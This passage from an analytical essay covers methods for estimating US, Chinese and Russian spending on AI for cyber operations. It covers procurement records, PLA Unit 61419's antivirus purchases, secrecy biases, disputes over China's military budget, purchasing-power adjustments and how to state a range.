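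General-purpose models make product names even less informative. In an October 2024 notice, the PLA sought models from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, to run on an office network, IANS reports. On its face, that request concerns AI but not cyber. By September 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer had found that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits on its own. If a hacking unit ordered such a model today, the notice might not need to mention hacking, and the analyst would have to rely on the buyer's identity.

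### Unit 61419 and its antivirus software

A 2019 case shows how much an analyst can infer from the buyer and the details of an order. Recorded Future's *China's PLA Unit 61419 Purchasing Foreign Antivirus Products, Likely for Exploitation* is based on six procurement documents from Unit 61419, then part of the Strategic Support Force. They list 14 antivirus products from nine foreign suppliers, including Kaspersky, McAfee, Symantec and Trend Micro. Although antivirus software is defensive, the security firm concluded that the unit probably wanted it for hacking.

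The first clue is the buyer. The Project 2049 Institute, a US think tank, identified the unit in 2011 as a signals intelligence bureau focused on Japan and Korea. Japanese police later linked the unit to Tick, a hacking group that mostly attacks Japanese targets, though Recorded Future considers that link hard to confirm. The documents all list the same contact, a "Mr. Yu", and the same street address in Qingdao, where a hotel stands in front of a walled compound. An analyst can use details like these to connect a notice to a unit it doesn't name.

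A small number of copies of many rival antivirus products looks more like the stock of a test laboratory than software for ordinary office use. In 2014 Chinese officials had dropped Kaspersky and Symantec from the government's list of approved security suppliers, leaving five Chinese companies. Each license was for 10 to 30 terminals, for a total of 210, which is too few to protect a whole bureau. An office also normally settles on one antivirus product, because two on the same machine tend to interfere with each other.

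The unit also asked for English versions of the antivirus products. Recorded Future's researchers told Cimpanu, in *Chinese military unit accused of cyber-espionage bought multiple Western antivirus products*, that these would be hard for the average system operator in China to use. A laboratory studying how exposed Chinese users were would have chosen Chinese versions. English versions are closer to what many targets abroad have on their computers.

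Recorded Future suggests that the unit could test its own malware against the products until none of them detected it, or take the products apart to look for flaws that would let the unit into the computers they protect.

Several innocent explanations remain. Defenders also run suspicious files through many antivirus products, because each one recognizes different threats. A military laboratory might compare foreign products to improve Chinese ones, or check them for backdoors. In 2014 the Ministry of Public Security had warned that Symantec's software contained some. In those cases the English versions could simply be what the local intermediaries had in stock.

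Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than it looks. Recorded Future points out that Tick exploited two previously unknown flaws in Trend Micro products in the summer of 2019 and that the unit sought Trend Micro software in November. But the purchase came after the attack and was for a different product, so it can't have supplied those flaws. The firm also mentions hackers who posed as McAfee in 2020, but they belonged to another group and used a genuine copy of the software hosted on a public website, so they didn't need a military purchase.

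Cimpanu's article adds the detail about intermediaries, but it is not independent confirmation because Recorded Future owns the site that published it. The article also gives the range of licenses as 10 to 20, while the firm's own table goes up to 30.

An analyst can combine the clues with rough arithmetic, shown here with invented numbers. Suppose the analyst starts with a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a security purchase by an unknown military unit is for offense. Suppose also that offensive buyers are three times as likely as defensive ones to be this kind of unit, twice as likely to want this mix of products, and three times as likely to want English versions. The odds then become 18 to 4, a probability of 82%.

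The multiplication assumes that the clues are independent, which is doubtful. A defensive laboratory that had decided to study foreign products might well want them in English too. If the language clue is then worth a factor of only 1.2, the odds fall to 7.2 to 4 and the probability of offense to 64%. Offense is still the more likely explanation. The same problem affects CSET's title check and language model, because two signs that share a cause provide less evidence than two independent ones.

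Even a confident judgment about offense would add nothing to an estimate of AI spending. Some antivirus products use machine learning, but there is no sign that the unit wanted them for that reason.

### A scale for offensive purpose

Labeling each record only "offensive" or "not offensive" would hide most of these differences. A graded scale preserves them and lets readers apply a stricter standard if they want one. This scale grades only offense, so a record needs a separate grade for AI.

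| Grade | What the record shows | How to treat the money |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | A word such as "cyber" or "intelligent", with no task | Leave out |
| Shared capability | A task that attackers and defenders both perform, such as finding software flaws | Upper estimate only |
| Circumstantial case | A neutral product, but a buyer and details that point to offense | Upper estimate only, with the reasoning written out |
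| Stated attack function | The product must carry out attacks, but the record does not say against whom | List separately as probable |
| Stated offensive use | Officials say that the product or project is for offensive operations | Minimum estimate |

Cyber Command's AI project has the highest grade. Its budget documents list offensive operations as one of four purposes. The grade applies only to the money for offensive operations, and the documents do not show how much that is.

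The Anhui range belongs one step lower, under "stated attack function", because the unit specified attack and penetration but didn't say whether the range's users would be attackers or defenders. Another document could change that grade. If the unit later asked its supplier to reproduce a particular foreign power grid or military network on the range, training for offense would be by far the most likely explanation. If the range turned out to belong to a school for network administrators, the notice would drop to "shared capability".

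## How secrecy biases estimates, and in which direction

An analyst can sort every record correctly and still get a total that is far from the truth, because secrecy decides which records are public in the first place. A simple model shows where the errors enter:

amount counted = true spending × coverage × recall + false positives

Coverage is the share of real spending that appears in any public source. Recall is the share of that published spending that the analyst's search finds. False positives are sums the analyst counts by mistake, such as an order for office servers that looked like AI spending.

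Suppose two countries each spend $1,000 million a year on AI for cyber operations, and the same analyst searches both countries' records equally well. The figure is invented.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| True spending | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Coverage | 60% | 20% |
| Spending in public records | 600 | 200 |
| Found by the search (80% recall) | 480 | 160 |
| False positives | 60 | 20 |
| Amount counted | 540 | 180 |

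Country A seems to spend three times as much as Country B. Correcting for precision and recall changes the totals to $600 million and $200 million, but the ratio stays the same. Only dividing by coverage would close the gap, and the analyst cannot measure coverage from the public records alone. If the analyst guesses that Country B's coverage is between 10% and 40%, its estimated spending ranges from $500 million to $2 billion.

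An analyst can roughly estimate what share of purchases, by number, appears in public procurement records by listing purchases known from company filings, court cases or leaks and checking how many have a public record. If 5 out of 20 do, the share is about 25%, though with so few cases it could be anywhere from 9% to 49%. The true figure is probably toward the lower end, because purchases that outsiders have heard of are likely to be less secret than most.

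### Errors that make the total too low

Secret annexes and unpublished tenders both hide spending, but they affect estimates differently. In the United States, money in a secret annex usually still counts toward some published total, so the annex lowers the minimum estimate but not the maximum. A Chinese unit that buys from a company it has already cleared may leave no public record, and China publishes no detailed total from which an analyst could infer the purchase.

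China's official defense budget and PLA tenders also leave out spending by civilian security ministries. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2025) puts the Chinese central government's 2024 budget for public security at $32 billion. Total internal security spending is almost certainly much higher, because local governments pay for a large part of it.

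Commercial AI models create a newer problem, because an estimate that misses their use understates spending only slightly but may miss a great deal of activity. Subscriptions for four operators at an assumed $200 a month each would cost $9,600 a year, just under the $10,000 threshold for reporting a US contract. A unit that downloads an open model pays only for the computers that run it. The US Department of Defense found that by 2024 hackers linked to the Chinese state were using AI to scout networks, deceive people into giving them access, and refine the commands they ran.

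### Errors that make it too high

Sellers and officials have reasons to call a product AI. The US Department of Defense looked at the military systems that Chinese companies advertised in 2024 and judged their AI features to be either aspirations or modest functions for narrow tasks. The uncrewed systems generally still needed people to set fixed targets in advance, steer them remotely or give them extensive instructions. An analyst who relies on the product's name will count the full price of such a system as AI spending.

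Ceiling values and unfunded requests both inflate a total by including money that an agency may never spend. Repeated announcements of the same purchase are harder to notice. Suppose an agency puts $10 million for a hacking tool in its budget book and then signs a contract for that amount. The company announces the contract at its ceiling value of $50 million, and a subcontractor later reports its own $3 million share. Someone who adds all four figures gets $73 million for a $10 million purchase.

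A lack of public records is weak evidence against a large program, though some analysts also treat secrecy as proof of size, reasoning that a government with nothing to hide would publish more. An outsider would find no records if the program were large and well hidden, and also if it did not exist. Suppose a large program would leave some public trace 30% of the time. The probability of finding no trace is then 70% if the program exists and 100% if it does not, so finding none makes a large program slightly less likely.

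The next table shows how each kind of source can mislead.

| Source | What makes the estimate too low | What makes it too high |
|---|---|---|
| US justification books | Secret annexes; AI in lines with other names | Requests that Congress cuts; old work with a new AI label |
| US residuals | AI inside the lines already subtracted | Ordinary costs left in the remainder |
| US contract records | Classified contracts, government staff, missing subcontracts | Ceiling values; running totals added together |
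| Leaked 2013 budget | Military intelligence money; growth since 2013 | Requests made before spending cuts |
| Chinese tenders | Restricted or deleted notices; civilian ministries | Failed or repeated tenders; wide definitions of AI |
| Chinese award notices | Missing prices; secret purchases never posted | Sales between state-owned companies; undelivered orders |
| Shares applied to China's official budget | Spending outside that budget | A share of notices treated as a share of money |

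Upward and downward errors rarely cancel out. An analyst can remove many of the upward errors, for example by counting obligations instead of ceilings and by matching each contract to its budget line. Most of the downward errors remain, because secret contracts do not appear in public databases. A careful minimum built from named lines and obligations is therefore almost always too low, while a residual is usually too high.

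### Why trends mislead too

A biased source reliably shows the direction of change in spending only if the bias stays the same. Leaving false positives aside, the ratio of one year's count to the previous year's equals the same ratio for actual spending, multiplied by the ratios for coverage and recall. Suppose recall is constant. If spending is flat but coverage rises from 20% to 30%, the count grows by 50%. If spending grows by 10% but coverage falls from 20% to 15%, the count drops by 17.5%, so a real increase looks like a cut.

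Both problems have affected these records. The PLA moved its purchases onto its public website in stages, so the number of public notices rose as the site expanded. Cyber Command first labeled some of its funding as AI in 2026, which made the growth that followed look far larger than it was.

A comparison group can reveal a change in openness. If AI notices rise by 40% in a year while all notices of the same type from the same buyers rise by 35%, AI's share of notices has grown by less than 4%, and most of the increase probably comes from buyers publishing more. To test for relabeling, the analyst can reclassify a sample of older records under the current definition. If many of the old projects would now count as AI, part of the growth comes from relabeling.

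### The dispute over China's military spending

The same errors appear in the much older debate over China's total military spending. China announces one official figure a year, and outside estimates range from about a third above that figure to three times as much.

China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026* (2026), citing the finance ministry's draft, reports an official 2026 budget of about 1.91 trillion yuan, up 7%. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, a guide by a Washington think tank, converts this to $276.7 billion and gives the 2025 budget as $244.8 billion, an increase of 13% in dollars. The extra growth comes entirely from the exchange rates used for the two years, so growth is better calculated in yuan.

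Nearly all analysts outside China agree that its official defense budget is incomplete. According to CSIS, it leaves out some military research, parts of the space program, mobilization funds, the running costs that provinces pay for military bases, and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under military command. It also includes a few things that other countries fund outside their defense budgets, such as disaster relief and offices for retired senior officers.

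The estimates below are for different years, so the last column compares each with the official budget for its own year.

| Estimate | Year | Billions of dollars | Multiple of official budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) | 2025 | 336 | 1.4 |
| US Department of Defense | 2024 | 304–377 | 1.3–1.6 |
| Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham | 2024 | 471 | 2.0 |
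| The Economist | 2025 | 599 | 2.4 |
| American Enterprise Institute (AEI) | 2022 | 711 | 3.1 |

The first estimate is from SIPRI (2026), whose database is the usual source for comparing countries. The Economist's figure comes from Econostrum's *America’s Allies Now Outspend the US in Defense Purchasing Power* (2026). The highest figure is from AEI, another Washington think tank, and Eaglen explains how it was calculated in *China’s Hidden Military Spending*. Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024) criticize such high estimates in *Estimating China’s Defense Spending*.

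In December 2024, the Pentagon estimated Chinese military spending at $330 billion to $450 billion, or 40% to 90% above the official budget, according to *DOD estimates actual Chinese military spending between $330B and $450B* (Bertuca, 2024). Those percentages imply an official budget of about $236 billion, which matches Eaglen's figure for 2024, so the range was probably for that year. A year later, the Pentagon estimated 2024 spending at $304 billion to $377 billion. The midpoint had fallen by about $50 billion, although what China had spent had not changed. The likely cause is a change of method, because the earlier range took purchasing power into account, while the later explanation lists only extra budget items.

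Older estimates were much further above the official figure. In 2002, according to CSIS, the Pentagon thought actual spending might be as much as four times the announced budget. If that was right, and the multiple has since fallen to about 1.5, the official budget has grown by a factor about 2.7 times that of actual spending, because it now includes a larger share of the money. If the old estimate was simply too high, there was no such effect. An analyst who relies on official growth rates has to decide which explanation is more likely.

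### What a yuan buys

Adding the missing items explains only part of the gap between the estimates. The larger part comes from differences in price levels. In early 2024, a dollar exchanged for about 7.2 yuan, but 7.2 yuan bought more of some things in China than a dollar did in the United States, most clearly soldiers' time. Economists correct for this with purchasing power parity, an exchange rate based on what the same goods or work cost in each country.

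Eaglen starts with the official budget of $229 billion for 2022 and divides it into $68 billion for personnel, $76 billion for training and maintenance, and $85 billion for equipment. Adjusting for prices and labor costs raises these to $293 billion, $121 billion, and $135 billion. Adding $162 billion of omitted items brings the total to $711 billion. The personnel adjustment alone adds $225 billion, more than all the omitted items combined.

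China's military personnel illustrate the argument for adjusting. Eaglen puts their number at more than four million. At the market rate, $68 billion comes to about $17,000 per person, and the United States could not field a comparable force for that amount. Eaglen also cites a US intelligence estimate of about $700 billion, although outsiders can't check how the agencies reached it. Robertson (2024), in *The Military Rise of China*, uses price indexes and gets a more moderate result. He finds that China's defense purchasing power was 60% above the usual market-rate estimates and equal to 59% of the US defense budget in 2021, mostly because China has so many more people in uniform.

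Beaver (2024), in *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget*, notes that American officials and academics had the same arguments about the Soviet budget, and argues that the government should again train economists to do that kind of estimating. That is reasonable whichever side is right about the total.

Fravel and colleagues accept that prices matter but object to how the highest estimates handle them, particularly a 2019 estimate by Robertson that converted military pay at 1.2 yuan to the dollar. They compared actual salaries instead. A US Army sergeant with up to two years in the rank earns about $2,730 a month, and the Chinese equivalent earns about 7,300 yuan, which gives a rate of 2.7 yuan to the dollar. At that rate, China still has an advantage in labor costs, but it is less than half as large as Robertson's rate implies.

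In World Bank price data for 2017, the rate for machinery and equipment was 9.3 yuan to the dollar, while the market rate was 6.8. Equipment cost China more than the market rate implied because advanced equipment often depends on imported parts or on costly efforts to replace them. Adjusting the equipment budget for these prices should therefore make it smaller, but AEI's adjustment makes it 59% larger.

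In a rough calculation, changing these two choices lowers AEI's total from $711 billion to about $528 billion, with the list of what counts as military spending and everything else unchanged. AEI raised the $68 billion for personnel to $293 billion, but using the sergeants' pay would raise it to only about $183 billion. AEI also raised the $85 billion for equipment to $135 billion, while using the World Bank's equipment prices would lower it to about $62 billion. The calculation mixes prices from several years and is only an illustration.

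The comparison with the United States has a similar problem. Eaglen compares China's $711 billion, which includes paramilitary police and retirement payments, with a Pentagon budget of $742 billion. Fravel and colleagues add similar items to the American side, including $369 billion for veterans, and get US spending of up to $1.3 trillion in 2024. China's $471 billion is 36% of that, and Eaglen's total would be about 54%.

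Fravel and colleagues also argue that if China were spending nearly $700 billion a year, it should have more modern fighters, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than it does. Eaglen replies, in effect, that the Chinese navy is the largest in the world by number of ships. But a small patrol vessel adds as much to that count as a carrier does, and Fravel and colleagues note that the navy's total tonnage is lower than one would expect from a budget of that size.

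On the evidence, estimates that price people and equipment separately are better than those that don't, and the highest totals are probably too high. The right price for each category is still open to disagreement, and Fravel and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable choices would produce a range around their figure. With newer World Bank price data, the same method gave $474 billion.

### What the dispute means for AI and cyber operations

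None of these totals shows how much China spends on hacking, because both sides omit much of that spending. Eaglen left out China's state-sponsored hackers for lack of public data, and Fravel and colleagues left out intelligence programs because their budgets are secret. The two sides' totals can differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, but that disagreement is about soldiers' pay and police.

Even so, the choice of prices affects any AI estimate that starts from the defense budget. CSET assumed that AI's share of China's equipment spending was the same as its share of public contracts, 1.9%. Applying 1.9% to AEI's equipment figure for 2022 gives $1.6 billion at the market exchange rate, $2.6 billion after AEI's price adjustment and $1.2 billion with World Bank equipment prices. CSET also assumed that equipment made up 41% of the budget, based on 2017 data, which is fairly close to the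 42.4% for 2024 in figures that China later reported to the United Nations, according to CSIS.

For a cyber unit, the important prices are those of engineers and computing. Suppose a unit spends 60 million yuan on engineers and 40 million on chips and cloud services. At the market rate of 7.2 yuan per dollar, the total is $13.9 million. Suppose also that an engineer who would cost $200,000 a year in the United States costs 600,000 yuan in China, or 3 yuan per dollar. The engineers' work is worth $20 million at American prices, and the whole budget is worth $25.6 million if the chips and cloud services are still converted at the market rate. If export controls make the chips and cloud services 30% more expensive than on the open market, the total falls to $24.3 million.

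Soldiers' pay is a poor guide to what an engineer costs the Chinese military. The US Department of Defense expects the PLA's personnel costs to rise because the PLA is recruiting science and engineering graduates, who can often earn more in civilian jobs. China's cost advantage is therefore likely to be smaller for programmers than for ordinary soldiers. It also shrinks as more of the budget goes to computing instead of salaries.

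Fravel and colleagues convert $34.8 billion of additional research spending at the market exchange rate, without adjusting for labor costs, although much of it presumably pays Chinese scientists and engineers. This makes their total somewhat conservative. The missing adjustment matters more for cyber work than for shipbuilding.

An analyst should adjust for price differences only when comparing how much two countries' money can buy. For a minimum estimate based on contracts, the yuan amount converted at the market rate is better, because others can check it against the notices. The analyst can give the adjusted amount beside it and state the assumed cost of an engineer.

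### Russia, where the secret share is known

Russia is different from both the United States and China. It hides the contents of much of its federal budget, but analysts can estimate how large the hidden part is. The Gaidar Institute, a Russian economic research organization, estimated that 28.6% of federal spending was secret in 2025, according to *War Spending Pushes Russia’s Classified Budget Outlays to Post-Soviet High*, a 2026 article in The Moscow Times. The share was 24.9% in 2024 and 15.1% in 2021, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia stopped publishing detailed spending data in 2022, so the institute had to reconstruct the figures from partial information.

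Russia was already classifying part of its budget before the war in Ukraine. *Defence expenditures, secrecy and state programmes in the Russian federal budget* (2024) reports that secret spending rose from about 10% of total federal spending in 2011 to 20% in 2016.

Whether a figure covers planned or actual spending also matters. Mironenko calculates in *Secret spending hits record level* that officials had planned to classify more than 13 trillion of the 41.5 trillion rubles in Russia's 2025 budget, or 31.6%. The later estimate of 28.6% covers what the government spent. The three-point difference could come from changes during the year or from different methods, so it does not show that Russia became more open.

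A much larger share of the budget's defense section is secret. SIPRI estimates that this share rose from 73% in 2024 to about 79% in 2025. In the draft for 2026 it was 84%, or 10.85 trillion of 12.93 trillion rubles, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Yet Again Increases Military Budget* (2025). An estimate of cyber spending also needs to include the budget's separate national security section, which pays for the police and security services.

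A known secret share sets an upper limit on hidden spending, since no secret cyber program in the defense section can cost more than the 10.85 trillion rubles. That limit is far too high to be useful by itself, but the share is more useful for correcting trends. Suppose the open part of the defense section contained 100 million rubles for AI in 2024 and 90 million in 2025, an apparent fall of 10%. The open part was 27% of the section in 2024 and 21% in 2025. Dividing each amount by that year's open share gives 370 million and 429 million rubles, a rise of 16%.

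Officials probably classify AI spending at a higher rate than the rest of the section, because pensions and housing are safer to publish than hacking tools, but the correction assumes the rates are the same. If only 5% of the AI money was open in both years, the drop from 100 million to 90 million rubles was real. An analyst can use the Russian data to see how average coverage has changed, but needs separate evidence about cyber programs before applying that average to them.

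China publishes no equivalent figure. Its official budget is a single total with no line marked secret, and much of the disputed spending is outside that total. The United States publishes the amounts of many classified lines but spreads others among ordinary accounts. Russia discloses more than either country about how much of its budget it classifies, although it has become more secretive about almost everything else.

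### How to state a result

A useful estimate has a range instead of a single number. It should specify the stage of the money and the definition of AI and cyber operations, list the known biases with their directions, and name the record that would change the result. For Cyber Command, the statement could read:

For fiscal year 2027, Cyber Command requested at least $138 million for AI in cyber operations, and perhaps as much as $2.0 billion. The lower figure is money that officials labeled as AI, for both offense and defense. It is too low because it leaves out AI work budgeted under other names. The upper figure adds all the money that the public breakdown leaves unexplained. Some of that money goes to ordinary running costs, which makes the figure too high, although any AI in the research and procurement lines already subtracted could bias it downward. Congress has not yet approved the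 request. The command's operation and maintenance book would narrow the range.

The range includes every amount consistent with the records. Those amounts are not necessarily equally likely, and the true figure may not be near the middle. If the analyst has a reason to favor the lower end, such as the number of staff the command has to pay, that judgment belongs in a separate sentence where readers can disagree with it.

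An estimate for China may have no upper bound. The priced award notices support a minimum for planned AI purchases of all kinds, but no public record shows how much the Ministry of State Security could be spending at most. Reporting "at least" the minimum is better than inventing a maximum. The estimate should also give the date the notices were collected, because notices disappear and a later search may find fewer.

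If the analyst's coverage figure for each of two countries could be wrong by a factor of two, the ratio between their spending could be wrong by a factor of four. A three-to-one ratio between two minimum estimates, like the one in the invented example, is then compatible with equal spending. The analyst should compare countries only after estimating coverage for each, or else present the two figures separately and leave out the ratio.

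### Money and capability

Even an accurate spending figure would reveal little about how well a country can attack or defend networks. Fravel and colleagues call budgets "inputs, rather than outputs". They could compare their estimate with the number of aircraft and submarines China has, but a cyber force has no such equipment to count. Public lists of known attacks also have poor coverage, and may omit the most successful operations because nobody has discovered them.

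Prices and waste further weaken the connection between spending and capability. The US Department of Defense notes that China's state-owned arms makers face little competition and little incentive to reduce costs. Weak competition and collusion among bidders both raise spending without making any tool work better.

Much of the value of a hacking operation also comes from spending in earlier years. Access to a foreign network, a collection of software flaws and a trained team can all outlast the budget that paid for them. A country that cuts spending this year may still be using what it built over the previous five, just as it may have little to show at first for a doubled budget.

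Commercial and open models further weaken the connection between spending and results. One unit might spend $10 million developing its own system for finding software flaws, while another downloads a capable model and spends $100,000 on computing. If the two systems find the same flaws, the first unit has spent a hundred times as much for the same result. The tool reportedly used against the South Korean banks was open-source and ran on a DeepSeek model, so it would not have required a large procurement budget.

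Budgets include money spent on failed projects. For example, the budget for Cyber Command's 90-day pilots covers the tools that its operators drop as well as those they keep.
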